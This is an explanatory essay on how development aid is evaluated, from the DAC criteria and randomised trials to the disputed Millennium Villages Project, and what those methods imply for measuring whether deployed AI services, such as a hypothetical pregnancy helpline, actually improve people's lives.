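# What the evaluation of development aid teaches about measuring the real impact of deployed AI systems

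## How development aid is evaluated

Development aid is money, goods and expertise that governments, international bodies and charities provide to poorer countries to improve lives there. Aid evaluation is the organised attempt to find out what the spending achieves. The field has its own institutions and vocabulary, a set of standard questions that dates from 1991 and, since about 2000, a fast-growing stock of experiments. People who use artificial intelligence (AI) in clinics, schools and farm advice now face the same problem. They usually know how well a system answers test questions and how many people have opened it, but these figures do not measure whether those people end up healthier or better taught than they would have been without it. Aid evaluators have worked on this question for several decades and have made mistakes in answering it.

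### Why aid needs formal evaluation

The people harmed when aid fails cannot punish those responsible, whereas bus riders can vote against a mayor who lets the buses fail. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, attributed this to geography. Taxpayers in the donor country can vote there but never see the clinic they paid for, while the people who live near the clinic know whether it has any medicines but cannot vote in the donor country. Many officials share responsibility for the result, and none of them is held accountable for it.

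The gap between those who pay for aid and those who benefit from it affects how aid staff spend their time. Supervisors can easily check budgets, procurement and the hiring of consultants, so staff attend to those. Svensson cites interviews at Sida, the Swedish aid agency, in which only 2% of respondents said that promotion depended on how a person's past projects had performed. Many of Sida's country departments disbursed as much as 40% of the year's money in the last two months of the budget year. Both figures come from one agency, and Svensson concedes that the evidence on these incentives is mostly case studies and anecdote.

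Formal evaluation is an imperfect substitute for the missing customers and voters. Svensson points out that an agency that evaluates itself may prefer weak studies because nobody can draw firm conclusions from them. Even a strong study changes nothing if no one has to act on it. Donor governments recognised part of this problem in 1991, when they agreed on evaluation principles through the Development Assistance Committee (DAC) of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Under these principles, which the OECD's *Evaluating Development Co-operation* summarises, evaluators should be independent of the managers who plan and deliver aid, and agencies should make the results widely available.

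An AI service has the same gap when a foundation pays for it and poor people use it for free. A company that sells a chatbot does hear from unhappy customers, but customers can tell more easily whether an answer was pleasant than whether it was right.

### The DAC criteria

The 1991 principles also contained five criteria for judging an aid programme: relevance, effectiveness, efficiency, impact and sustainability. A 2002 glossary defined the terms. In 2018 and 2019 the committee's evaluation network consulted users of the criteria, rewrote the definitions and added a sixth criterion, coherence, partly to stop evaluators from studying a project in isolation. The committee adopted the new set on 10 December 2019, and the OECD's *Better Criteria for Better Evaluation* gives the full definitions.

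To see how the criteria apply to AI, suppose a charity runs a free helpline for pregnant women in a poor rural region. A woman sends a message in her own language and a language model replies. If she describes a danger sign, such as bleeding or a severe headache, the reply tells her to go to a clinic that day. Similar services exist. PROMPTS, a text-message platform with an AI component that the non-profit Jacaranda Health runs in Kenya, had more than 750,000 women enrolled by November 2021, according to *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*.

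| Criterion | The OECD's question | What evaluators assess | The question for the helpline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Is the intervention doing the right things? | Whether aims and design suit the needs and priorities of the people served and of partner institutions, and still suit them when circumstances change | Do women here lack information, or do they lack transport and a staffed clinic? |
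| Coherence | How well does the intervention fit? | Whether it is compatible with other work in the same country, sector or institution | Does its advice agree with what midwives tell the same women? |
| Effectiveness | Is the intervention achieving its objectives? | Whether it meets its objectives and produces results, and for which groups | Do more women with danger signs get care in time, including women who cannot read? |
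| Efficiency | How well are resources being used? | Whether results come economically and on time, compared with feasible alternatives | Would the same money do more if it paid for another nurse? |
| Impact | What difference does the intervention make? | Significant higher-level effects, good or bad, intended or not | Do fewer mothers and babies die, and do women stop consulting midwives? |
| Sustainability | Will the benefits last? | Whether the net benefits continue or are likely to | Who pays for the model, and who checks its answers, once the grant runs out? |

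Relevance comes first because a programme can do something well that few people wanted. The OECD's *Applying Evaluation Criteria Thoughtfully* gives the example of a polio vaccination drive in the last region where the virus circulates. The drive is a global priority, but residents may care more about water and sanitation. A similar mismatch would arise if a funder wanted to provide AI to a village that would rather have a second nurse.

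The OECD's consultation revealed that evaluators tend to work through all six criteria mechanically, whatever the purpose of the study, and the OECD warns against this in the revised text. A deeper limitation is that the criteria are questions with no method for answering them. An evaluator can address all six from files and interviews without establishing what would have happened without the programme.

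Aid evaluators use the word "impact" in two senses. As a DAC criterion, it refers to how large and lasting an effect is, such as whether deaths fall or whether institutions or norms change. In the phrase "impact evaluation", it refers to the difference between what happened with the programme and what would have happened without it, however small or short-lived. A study could estimate an impact in this causal sense by showing that the helpline raised clinic visits by a few points within three months, but that would not address the DAC criterion. Another study could document a steep fall in maternal deaths across the region, which is the kind of change the DAC criterion covers, without showing that the helpline contributed to it. The OECD acknowledges the confusion and responds that sound attribution belongs to all six criteria. From here on, "impact" on its own means the causal difference.

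### The theory of change

A theory of change is the stated chain of steps from an activity to its intended result, with the assumptions behind each step. Evaluators distinguish outputs, which are what a programme delivers, from outcomes, which are changes in people's knowledge, behaviour or condition. The helpline's outputs are answers on a phone. Its intended outcome, which depends on many further steps, is that a woman with a danger sign gets care in time.

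3ie's *Using the causal chain to make sense of the numbers* describes the causal chain as a funnel. (3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, funds and collects impact studies.) Of 100 people a project is meant to help, only some have heard of it, and fewer turn up. The number falls again at each later step: understanding what to do, agreeing with it, doing it and benefiting. For the helpline, the example below starts with 1,000 pregnant women who develop a danger sign and uses the following assumed shares.

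| Step | Share who pass it | Women left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached: has a phone and knows of the helpline | 60% | 600 |
| Used: sends a message about the symptom | 50% | 300 |
| Answered correctly | 95% | 285 |
| Understood the answer | 80% | 228 |
| Acted on it: travelled to the clinic | 40% | 91 |
| Care available on arrival | 60% | 55 |

Each share is a proportion of the women who completed the previous step, so the shares multiply: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.60 ≈ 0.055. Although the model is right 19 times in 20, only about 55 women in 1,000 follow its advice and reach a clinic that can treat them. A model that made no mistakes would raise that number to 58, while clinics that could provide care 80% of the time instead of 60% would raise it to 73.

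The calculation could overstate the helpline's benefit because it counts the 15 women who got a wrong answer as having gained nothing. Some of them may have been about to leave for the clinic when the reply told them to rest, and the harm to them should be subtracted from the benefit.

The shares are invented, but they are not unrealistically low. Kilkari, an Indian government service, makes weekly recorded calls about pregnancy and infant health to families' phones. *Optimising the reach of mobile health messaging programmes* reports that it covered 21% of pregnant women across 13 states in 2018. Calls reached more than 80% of that year's new subscribers at least once, and 39% stayed in the programme. Call records in *Assessing exposure to Kilkari* show that more than half of subscribers answered their first call only after the birth, too late for advice about pregnancy. People heard at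 least half the content in 48% of the calls they answered.

3ie complains that evaluators draw such chains but almost never collect data along them. Its example is two social funds, in Malawi and Zambia, which pay for projects that communities choose. Far more people knew of the fund in Malawi than in Zambia, but the same low percentage in both countries had taken an active part in the meeting that chose the project. It was therefore unsurprising that the evaluators found no effect on social capital, the trust and cooperation that the funds were supposed to build. Without the figures from the middle of the chain, they would have had no explanation for the null result.

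The middle is also worth measuring because effects there are often easier to detect. The World Bank's *Statistical Power and the Funnel of Attribution* gives an example, also with made-up numbers, of training that prepares firms to seek investors. Of 1,000 firms without the training, 250 want outside investment and 10 eventually get it. Suppose the training doubles both figures. With 1,000 firms in each group, researchers would be almost certain to detect the rise from 250 to 500, but would have only a 38% chance of detecting the rise from 10 to 20. An evaluator of the helpline who recorded only maternal deaths, which are rarer still, would probably find no effect even if the service worked.

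### Counterfactuals and randomised trials

Some of the 55 women would have gone to the clinic without the helpline, because a midwife or a mother told them to. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the programme. If 28 of the 55 would have got care regardless, the helpline's impact is the other 27 women in 1,000, or 2.7 percentage points.

Statisticians express the idea with two potential outcomes for each person. Let Y(1) be a woman's outcome if she uses the helpline, scored 1 if she gets care in time and 0 if she does not, and let Y(0) be her outcome if she does not use it. The effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, since she either used the helpline or did not. The statistician Paul Holland called this "the fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Development and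 Poverty Alleviation* (2019), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, explains how researchers get round the problem. They estimate the average effect on a group rather than the effect on each person, by comparing the group with a second one that would have fared the same without the programme.

Finding that second group is the hard part, and the obvious candidate is a bad one. Of the 1,000 women with danger signs, 300 used the helpline and 700 did not. Say that 180 of the users got care in time (60%), against 247 of the others (35%). The gap is 25 points, which would look splendid in an annual report. But women who ask for advice by phone may also have more schooling or live nearer to town. Suppose 153 of the users (51%) would have got care without any helpline. Writing E for an average, the gap breaks into two parts:

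E[Y(1) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | users] + (E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users])

Of the 25-point difference, the helpline accounts for 9 points. The other 16 are selection bias, the difference that would have existed between the two groups anyway. Selection bias can also make a programme look less effective than it is. In teaching material on a tutoring programme, J-PAL, a research network based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), notes that pupils who take up tutoring may be more motivated than the rest or may have lower grades. Real evaluations of digital services make this kind of comparison. *Exploring the implementation of an SMS-based digital health tool*, a study of PROMPTS in two informal settlements in Nairobi, compared women who had enrolled with women who had not.

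A randomised trial addresses selection by assigning people to groups at random. Suppose a lottery gives half of the region's pregnant women access to the helpline, and 1,000 women in each group later develop a danger sign. Education, distance and determination differ between the groups only by chance. Of the 1,000 women with a danger sign in each group, 400 get care in time without access to the helpline and 427 do with it.

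The difference of 2.7 percentage points is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being offered something, including on people who ignored the offer. Evaluators keep the 700 non-users in the calculation because dropping them would reintroduce the selection bias. This is also the figure a health ministry needs, because a ministry can offer a helpline but cannot make anyone use it. Evaluators calculate the effect on users by dividing this figure by the share of women offered the helpline who used it, which gives 2.7 ÷ 0.30 = 9 percentage points. This calculation is valid only if the offer had no effect on women who never sent a message and nobody in the comparison group got access.

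The 2.7-point difference could still have arisen by chance even if the helpline had no effect. With 1,000 women in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to 7.0 points. Researchers would need about 5,200 women with danger signs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

*The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program* describes a trial of Kilkari with 5,095 pregnant women in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, 2,695 of whom were randomly assigned to receive its calls. About 65% of those women listened to at least half the content of the calls they answered. The intention-to-treat analysis found no detectable effect on the main outcome, exclusive breastfeeding, with a ratio of 1.04 between the two groups and an interval from 0.88 to 1.23. An estimate adjusted for actual listening was 1.10, with a much wider interval from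 0.67 to 1.81. Use of modern reversible contraceptives was 3.7 percentage points higher in the group that received the calls, a modest but real effect for a service that had enrolled a total of more than ten million subscribers by 2019.

Researchers sometimes randomly assign whole clinics or villages instead of individuals, as they did with 40 Kenyan health facilities in the PROMPTS trial. One reason is that women talk to each other, so good advice may reach friends in the comparison group (a spillover). Random assignment cannot show whether a result will hold in another region or under another operator, which is the problem of external validity. And if women with bad experiences leave the study early, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, even if they were assigned at random.

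The result of an evaluation can also depend on when the outcome is measured. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a trial in India in which nurses at government clinics lost pay for frequent absence. Attendance improved substantially at first, and the researchers would have reported a success if they had stopped after a few months. By the end of the study the effect was zero, and anecdotal evidence suggested that nurses had learned to record their absences as exempt.

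### Effect sizes and comparisons without a lottery

The same result can sound large or small depending on how it is reported. The helpline raised the number of women who received timely care from 400 to 427. That is a relative rise of nearly 7%, an absolute rise of 2.7 percentage points, or one more woman treated in time for every 37 offered the helpline. In a medical example from 3ie, three trials found that circumcision cut men's risk of HIV infection by around half. In absolute terms, the risk fell from about 3.5% to 1.5%, so 50 men must be circumcised to prevent one case.

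Test scores have no natural unit, so researchers measure effects on them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose women in the comparison group score 50 on average in a quiz on danger signs, with an SD of 20, and women with access to the helpline average 54. The effect is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a woman in the middle of the comparison group would move up to about the 58th percentile. The unit lets researchers compare results from different tests, but the size of an effect in SD also depends on how widely scores spread in the population. If the SD were only 10, the same four points would count as 0.4 SD. For comparison, *The impact of development impact research* (Humphreys, 2025) cites an analysis of seven trials of microcredit, small loans that many people once expected to lift families out of poverty. The average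 gain in profit was less than 0.05 SD.

Sometimes evaluators cannot assign a programme by lot, because it has already started or covers a whole district. The most common fallback is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the group that got the programme and subtracts the change in a comparison group. Suppose timely care rises from 40% to 52% in the helpline's district, and from 38% to 47% in the district next door. Comparing the helpline's district before and after gives an effect of 12 points, and comparing the two districts at the end gives 5. Difference-in-differences gives 12 − 9 = 3, because it removes both the first district's head start and whatever improved care in both districts, such as a new road or a good harvest. This estimate rests on the assumption that the two districts would have changed by the same amount without the helpline. Figures from earlier years can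 make that assumption more or less believable, but cannot prove it.

### How this differs from a benchmark

AI developers mostly test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or a marking scheme. A benchmark score describes only the model's answers, which account for one of the six figures in the helpline's funnel, the 95%. It does not count the women who run out of phone credit, misread the reply or find the clinic shut, or estimate what they would have done without the model. Benchmarks compare one model with another, whereas an impact evaluation compares people who have a service with people who do not. Benchmarks are faster, since a developer can rerun one on every new version in an afternoon. A trial of a pregnancy service takes at least most of a year, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model. It makes sense to do both, and a four-level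 playbook for AI in development, discussed again with the farm adviser FarmerChat, starts with tests of the model and ends with trials of impact.

### The rise of randomised trials

Randomised trials were well established in medicine and American social policy long before development economists adopted them. Researchers in the United States had used lotteries to study income support and health insurance decades earlier. By the mid-1990s, according to the Center for Global Development's *A Nobel Prize for the Randomistas* (2019), the Mexican government was also using random assignment to evaluate PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor families who met certain conditions. Around that time, the economist Michael Kremer persuaded ICS Africa, a Dutch charity in Kenya, to try a similar approach.

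The programmes tested in Kenyan schools each had a sensible theory of change, but the results, listed by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, were mostly disappointing. Extra textbooks, in a trial that began in 1996, did not raise average test scores, although the ablest pupils gained. Flip charts had no effect. Deworming and school meals cut absence without improving scores. When teachers could earn bonuses for exam results, pupils did better on the exams that counted towards the bonus but no better on others, because the teachers had put their effort into test preparation.

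Two organisations turned a handful of studies into a large field of research: Innovations for Poverty Action, founded in 2002, and J-PAL, which Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo helped to set up at MIT in 2003. According to the American public radio station KUER, J-PAL's network grew from about 70 trials to just under 1,000, finished or under way, in less than 15 years. Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer shared the Nobel prize in 2019.

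Aid agencies moved more slowly. In 2004 the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, convened a working group to find out why sound impact evaluations were so rare. Its report, *When Will We Ever Learn* (Savedoff, Levine and Birdsall, 2006), distinguished impact evaluation from monitoring, which tracks money spent and teachers trained, and from process evaluation, which examines whether and why staff carried out a programme as planned. Agencies already did both reasonably well, but neither requires a comparison group, and few projects had one. Of 593 active projects at the Inter-American Development Bank, 97 reported data on their beneficiaries and only 18 had data on people outside the project. A review of 127 studies of community health insurance, which donors had promoted for decades, found two that could separate the effect of the schemes from other factors.

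Savedoff and colleagues attribute the shortage of impact evaluations more to incentives than to ignorance. A project manager has to pay for an evaluation while launching a programme, but the findings arrive years later and mostly help other people. Managers would benefit from evaluations of earlier programmes, but they have less incentive to fund their own. Savedoff and colleagues proposed a collective body to set standards and share the cost. The Center for Global Development credits the group's recommendations with leading to the creation of 3ie, which it dates to 2009.

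The number of impact evaluations then rose from fewer than 100 a year in the early 2000s to more than 1,000 a year by about 2015 and a peak of about 2,400 in 2022, according to 3ie, whose database now holds over 22,500. Randomised trials are the most common single method, though non-randomised designs, such as difference-in-differences, together make up just over half of the total. Coverage is uneven across countries, with more than 900 studies in Kenya and two in Mauritania.

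It is harder to say whether all this has improved aid. Humphreys, a political scientist who has run such trials for two decades, reports that a great many find no effect and that practitioners and researchers routinely expect too much. In one of Humphreys's own trials, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the International Rescue Committee ran a programme of elected village committees and local projects that reached about two million people, with another two million in the comparison group. To see whether villages now governed themselves better, the researchers gave $1,000 to each of 560 villages and tracked how the money was used. The two groups were identical on one measure after another.

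Results like that one led some donors to cut back or redesign similar programmes. But Humphreys also notes that there is little good evidence on the effects of impact evaluations themselves, and that decisions often come before the evidence. The World Food Programme, for example, moved largely from food to cash before the evidence was available, and later cited that evidence to support the change.

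## The Millennium Villages and the missing comparison group

In 2004 the Millennium Villages Project, led by the Columbia University economist Jeffrey Sachs, began delivering a large package of aid to Sauri, a cluster of villages in western Kenya. By the end of 2006 it was working in 14 clusters across sub-Saharan Africa. Sachs wanted to show that very poor rural areas could meet the Millennium Development Goals, the targets for poverty, schooling and health that world leaders adopted at the United Nations in 2000 and hoped to reach by 2015. The villages received fertiliser, insecticide-treated bednets, schools, clinics, HIV tests, small loans, roads, power lines and piped water, in a mix that varied by cluster.

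The Millennium Villages project was based on the theory of poverty traps. A family too poor to buy fertiliser harvests too little to save, so it is just as poor the next year, and illness or a bad road makes things worse. Enough aid for all these problems at once might get a village to the point where its economy could keep growing without help.

Clemens and Demombynes (2010), in *When Does Rigorous Impact Evaluation Make a Difference?*, put the cost of the Millennium Villages at $150 per villager per year for five years, roughly as much as the average villager earned. The project recommended expansion across Africa before anyone had evaluated its impact. In 2005 Sachs called for a fifteen-fold increase in aid to Kenya, to provide $1.5 billion a year for such villages there. By 2007 the project called itself "a solution to extreme poverty".

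Earlier packages of this kind gave reason for caution. In 1979 Kenya began a five-year scheme for 40,000 farming households, some of them in the same region as Sauri, with $22 million from the World Bank and another international fund. Five years after the scheme ended, the Bank concluded that it had had no lasting effect on farmers. A similar project in southwest China had raised incomes and savings by the time it closed, but five years later the average village outside the project had gained just as much. Researchers knew this only because they had also followed villages outside the project.

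### Trends inside and outside the villages

The Millennium Villages Project published its first evaluation in June 2010. It compared surveys of five village clusters at the start of the project with surveys three years later, and presented the differences as the project's effects. One of the "biggest impacts" it listed for Sauri was a fourfold rise in the share of households with a mobile phone. A before-and-after comparison measures a project's effects only if nothing would have changed in the villages without the project.

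Clemens, of the Center for Global Development, and Demombynes, of the World Bank, checked that assumption against the Demographic and Health Surveys, household surveys conducted in many poor countries about every five years. Public data covered the right years for three of the five clusters: Sauri in Kenya, Bonsaaso in Ghana and Pampaida in Nigeria. For each indicator, the two economists calculated a difference-in-differences estimate, using the rural parts of the surrounding region as the comparison group.

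Phone ownership in Sauri rose from 10% of households in 2005 to 40% in 2008, a gain of 30 percentage points. In the surrounding rural region it rose from 4% in 2003 to 53% in 2008. On a straight line, that is 49 points in five years, or just over 29 in three. The project's apparent effect on phone ownership almost disappears. Six of the comparisons look like this, with all changes in percentage points over three years (because of rounding, the last column can be a point out):

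| Cluster and indicator | Before and after in the villages | Change in the villages | Change in the surrounding rural region | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya: households with a mobile phone | 10% to 40% | +30 | +29 | 0 |
| Kenya: under-fives sleeping under a treated bednet | 10% to 62% | +52 | +31 | +21 |
| Kenya: births with a skilled attendant | 51% to 46% | −5 | +7 | −12 |
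| Kenya: under-twos who are stunted (too short for their age) | 62% to 38% | −24 | −2 | −22 |
| Ghana: households with improved sanitation | 4% to 60% | +56 | +12 | +44 |
| Nigeria: households with improved sanitation | 0% to 28% | +28 | +26 | +2 |

Some of the gains, notably the fall in stunting in Kenya and the new latrines in Ghana, remain almost as large after the comparison, while others shrink or disappear. In Kenya and Ghana, the difference-in-differences estimates were often about half the size of the before-and-after changes. The before-and-after method overstated progress by more than five points for 6 of 7 indicators in Kenya and 8 of 9 in Ghana, but for only 4 of 9 in Nigeria, where conditions outside the project were improving more slowly.

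Clemens and Demombynes do not regard their own figures as the true effects. The project had published no margins of error for its surveys, and Sauri may never have been typical of its region, since aid groups had already worked there for 15 years. The estimated effect also depends on how gains are measured. Sauri's maize yields rose from 1.9 to 5.0 tonnes per hectare. In the lowlands nearby, where farmers roughly doubled their use of fertiliser without the project, yields rose from about 0.6 to 1.25 tonnes between 2004 and 2007. Sauri gained more than four times as much in tonnes, but the project looks much less impressive in proportional terms, because Sauri's yields multiplied by 2.6 and its neighbours' by 2.2. Difference-in-differences cannot show which comparison is right when two places start from such different levels.

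### Five design faults and a cheap remedy

The project had also planned a fuller evaluation, which would compare ten of its clusters with one comparison cluster each. Clemens and Demombynes expected it to fail as well, for five reasons:

1. The project had chosen its sites partly for their political support and community commitment, which could help any programme succeed. It did not look for the same qualities in the comparison villages.
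2. Staff had too much discretion over the comparison villages. They drew one at random from up to three candidates, but the rules for choosing candidates did not specify how closely they had to match.
3. Nobody surveyed the comparison villages at the start, so a gap in year three might have existed in year zero.
4. Ten pairs were too few. Surveying 300 households per cluster does not help much when neighbours resemble one another, and the study could reliably detect only a fall in child mortality of 40% or more. Over five years that means 9.7% a year, more than twice the pace that the Millennium Development Goals required.
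5. The evaluation would stop after five years, although the project had promised growth that would continue without aid.

For the next round of villages, Clemens and Demombynes proposed using existing census and rainfall data to find about 20 pairs of similar clusters, then choosing by lot which cluster in each pair would get the package. Researchers would survey both clusters at the start and after 5, 10 and 15 years. At a deliberately high $100 per household, four surveys of 300 households in two clusters would cost 4 × 300 × 2 × $100 = $240,000, or 16% of the $1.5 million that the project spent on each treated village. Since the project already paid for most of these surveys, the main extra expense was a first survey in the comparison clusters, at $30,000 each. The design could have shown whether the package worked on average, but not which part of it worked or how any single site had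 done.

### The child-mortality claim in *The Lancet*

In May 2012 the project published results on its stated main outcome, deaths of children under five. *The effect of an integrated multisector model for achieving the Millennium Development Goals* (Pronyk, McClellan and colleagues, 2012), published in *The Lancet*, compared the villages after three years with both matched local sites and national trends. News coverage such as Medical Xpress' *Millennium Villages project shows coordinated efforts can accelerate progress towards MDGs* (2012) reported that child mortality had fallen by a third relative to the matched sites. The paper also stated that mortality was falling by 7.8% a year in the villages, three times as fast as the 2.6% in rural areas of the same countries.

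Two days later Demombynes and Prydz (2012), in *The Millennium Villages Project Impacts on Child Mortality*, identified two errors. The first was arithmetical. Researchers calculate child mortality from the births and deaths that mothers recall over a period of years. The "before" figure covered the five years before the project, so its midpoint was two and a half years before the start. The "after" figure covered the project's first three years, so its midpoint was one and a half years after the start. The midpoints are four years apart, but the original calculation of the annual decline used three years. A fall of 7.8% a year for three years leaves mortality at 0.922³ ≈ 0.78 of its starting level. Spread over four years, the same total decline is 5.9% a year.

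The other error was comparing the villages with a national figure of 2.6% that came from 2001 to 2010, largely from years before the project began. Child mortality started to fall much faster in several of these countries around the middle of the decade. In more recent surveys, the average national decline was 6.4% a year, slightly faster than in the project villages.

Pronyk acknowledged the errors and withdrew the comparison with national trends. This was a correction, and the rest of the paper stood, although *The New Transparency in Development Economics* (Clemens and Demombynes, 2013) calls it a retraction. Sachs, who had rejected this kind of comparison for two years, now agreed that the villages should be compared with national trends from the same period. The result against the matched local sites also stood, but GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, advised against taking it at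 face value because of how the project had selected those sites. Even the original 7.8% was very imprecise. Straight Statistics' *Development gurus forced to eat humble pie* reports a calculated 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 15.3%.

Outsiders found the second error quickly because they could download the national survey data for free. The project's own household data were not available to download, and when Clemens and Demombynes asked for them in 2011, the reply implied a wait of seven or eight years.

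### Two final evaluations

Two teams later evaluated the project as a whole and reached conclusions that seem hard to reconcile. In *The Millennium Villages Project* (2018), Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues, including Sachs, studied the ten clusters that ran for the full decade. In *Aiming High and Falling Low* (2019), Masset, García Hombrados and Acharya studied a later site in northern Ghana, which the British aid ministry had funded on condition that independent researchers evaluate it.

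| | Mitchell and colleagues | Masset and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Project villages | Core areas of 10 clusters in 10 countries | 35 villages in one part of Ghana |
| Duration of the project | 10 years, 2005–2015 | Under 5 years, 2012–2016 |
| Comparison villages | Usually 5 per cluster, chosen in 2015 | 68, chosen in 2012 |
| First survey of the comparison villages | At the end | Before the project started |
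| Main result | 30 of 40 outcomes better in project villages | 7 of 29 indicators improved |
| Under-fives sleeping under a bednet | 21 points higher | 39 points higher |
| Deaths under five per 1,000 births | 23 fewer (interval: 6 to 40 fewer) | 4 more (interval: roughly 36 fewer to 45 more) |
| Poverty measured by what households consume | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

Masset and colleagues object that the count of 30 out of 40 includes four measures of bednets and four of malaria, and that some of the others, such as the use of fertiliser and improved seeds, measure things the project supplied or subsidised. But the list also contains real improvements in health. In the ten clusters, 19% of young children tested positive for malaria, against 34% in the comparison villages. The share of people living on less than $1.25 a day was 60% in both groups, although project households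 owned more assets. The project met 10 of its 31 targets and clearly missed 16, with the other five uncertain.

Mitchell and colleagues had to reconstruct a comparison group ten years late. They used old surveys and maps to find villages that had resembled the project villages in 2005, and fixed their method before collecting the final data. For Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania, the three countries with the largest estimated effects, they had only geographical information to match on. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the project worked best there or the matching was poor.

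The survey taken in northern Ghana before the project started shows how badly an evaluation without a baseline can mislead. In the villages about to join the project, 69 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five, against 104 in the comparison villages. The gap of 35 may have been chance, but it is larger than the difference of 23 that Mitchell and colleagues found at the end of the decade and attribute to the project. An evaluator who surveyed the villages only at the end might have credited the project with a difference that was already there. The same evaluator would have missed most of the 39-percentage-point gain in bednet use, because children in the project's villages started out 24 points less likely to sleep under a bednet than children elsewhere.

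Masset and colleagues overstate their case in the other direction. They write that poverty, nutrition and mortality were "totally unaffected", but their mortality estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the one in the ten clusters. They also found that income poverty fell by about 9 points, although consumption did not change. Their bednet result is weakened by one of their own checks, which compared two groups of villages outside the project, in different districts, and found a spurious "effect" of 36 points on bednets. The check was harsh, because the districts differ in ethnic make-up and administration, but it shows how far nearby places can diverge without the project.

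*Reconciling Evaluations of the Millennium Villages Project* (Gelman, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) tries to explain the disagreement. Its four authors acknowledge that they are not neutral. Sachs led the project, Sonia Sachs oversaw its health work, and all four had helped to write the 2018 evaluation. They point out that the first two or three years went into building clinics and roads and hiring staff, so a project of under five years had little time to show results. Effects also varied widely among the ten clusters, and a single site could easily fall below the average. Masset and colleagues had averaged the effect over all the years after the start, which understates any benefit that builds up gradually, and had treated statistically insignificant results as zero. The rest of the disagreement depends on what the project was expected to achieve. Reaching a third of its targets is a failure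 for a plan to meet the Millennium Development Goals, but may be encouraging for a demonstration that someone can run such a complicated package at all.

These explanations are plausible, but the data to test the most important one do not exist. If effects took years to appear, the gap between project and comparison villages in the ten clusters should have widened over time, but nobody surveyed those comparison villages before 2015. Masset and colleagues conclude that the package in Ghana, at $88 per person a year, cost more than its parts would have separately. Gelman and colleagues consider the cost data too limited to support that conclusion, but they concede the critics' main point, that the project should have had a control group from the beginning.

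### When rigour is worth its cost

The project's leaders had reasons for not having a comparison group. Earlier trials had already tested many parts of the package, and they wanted to find out whether a team could deliver all of it in a poor village within a fixed budget, which does not require a comparison group. They also lacked the money to work in other villages and offer them the same help later. Sachs thought it unethical to survey poor people intensively and give them nothing. When critics pressed for better evidence, project staff replied that relieving suffering should not have to wait for a trial.

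The argument about feasibility is sound to a point, because a team can show that it built the clinics and distributed the nets without knowing what would have happened otherwise. But the project claimed much more, and proving that bednets prevent malaria does not prove that a package containing them will start lasting economic growth. The ethical objection is weaker, because the project could never have reached every village in Africa, and most would have gone without it whether or not anyone surveyed them. Money spent on an expensive package also can't be spent on cheaper help. Clemens and Demombynes (2013) calculate that the Ghana site cost about $4,500 per household, while a supply of treated nets costs about $10.

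In their 2010 paper, they argue that rigorous evaluation is worth the cost for some programmes, namely those where good evidence is fairly cheap to collect, the decision can wait for the results, and a wrong decision would do serious damage. It also helps if there is too little money to serve everyone at once, since some people will have to go without anyway. Strong interests on both sides make an objective test more valuable. The programme studied should also resemble the expanded version that would follow.

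The two economists judged that the Millennium Villages met all six conditions. The last is the most doubtful, because governments would probably run a larger version, and the economists later noted that the same programme can do worse when a government runs it. Waiting also delays the benefits if the programme works. But the project's record strengthens the case for waiting, because it ran for ten years without reaching the point of expansion across the continent, and a trial that began in 2005 could have finished in that time.

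### The same error in AI deployments

Wilder and Zhou (2025) argue in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards* that researchers who build AI systems for charities and public agencies often evaluate them the way the project first evaluated its villages. When a partner organisation does not want to assign a system at random, the researchers report how outcomes changed after the launch. Wilder and Zhou, who work in machine learning and operations research, blame this partly on academic incentives. Conferences reward papers that put a new method into use, so researchers treat deployment as the goal, and reviewers do not always ask whether it helped anyone. Their position paper deliberately avoids criticising particular projects and does not count how many make this mistake.

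They use a hypothetical graph to show how a before-and-after gain can conceal a loss. The same thing can happen with invented numbers for the pregnancy helpline. Suppose that the share of women with danger signs who get care in time was already rising by two points a month when the helpline opened, after month 6:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
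| Actual share (%) | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 54 | 55 | 56 |
| Earlier trend, continued (%) | | | | | | | 52 | 54 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 62 |

The average was 45% in the six months before the launch and 53.5% in the six months after, so a before-and-after comparison shows a gain of 8.5 points. But if the earlier trend had continued, the later average would have been 57%. The helpline therefore appears to have lowered the average by 3.5 points, perhaps because some women waited for a reply instead of going straight to the clinic.

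The second calculation is an interrupted time series. The evaluator fits a trend to the months before the launch, extends it, and uses the extension as the counterfactual. In its simplest form the model is

Y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·(t − 6)·D(t) + error

where Y(t) is the outcome in month t and D(t) is 0 before the launch and 1 afterwards. The coefficient b is the old trend, c is any sudden jump at the launch, and d is the change in the trend. Here b is 2, c is 0 and d is −1: nothing happened at once, but progress slowed by a point a month.

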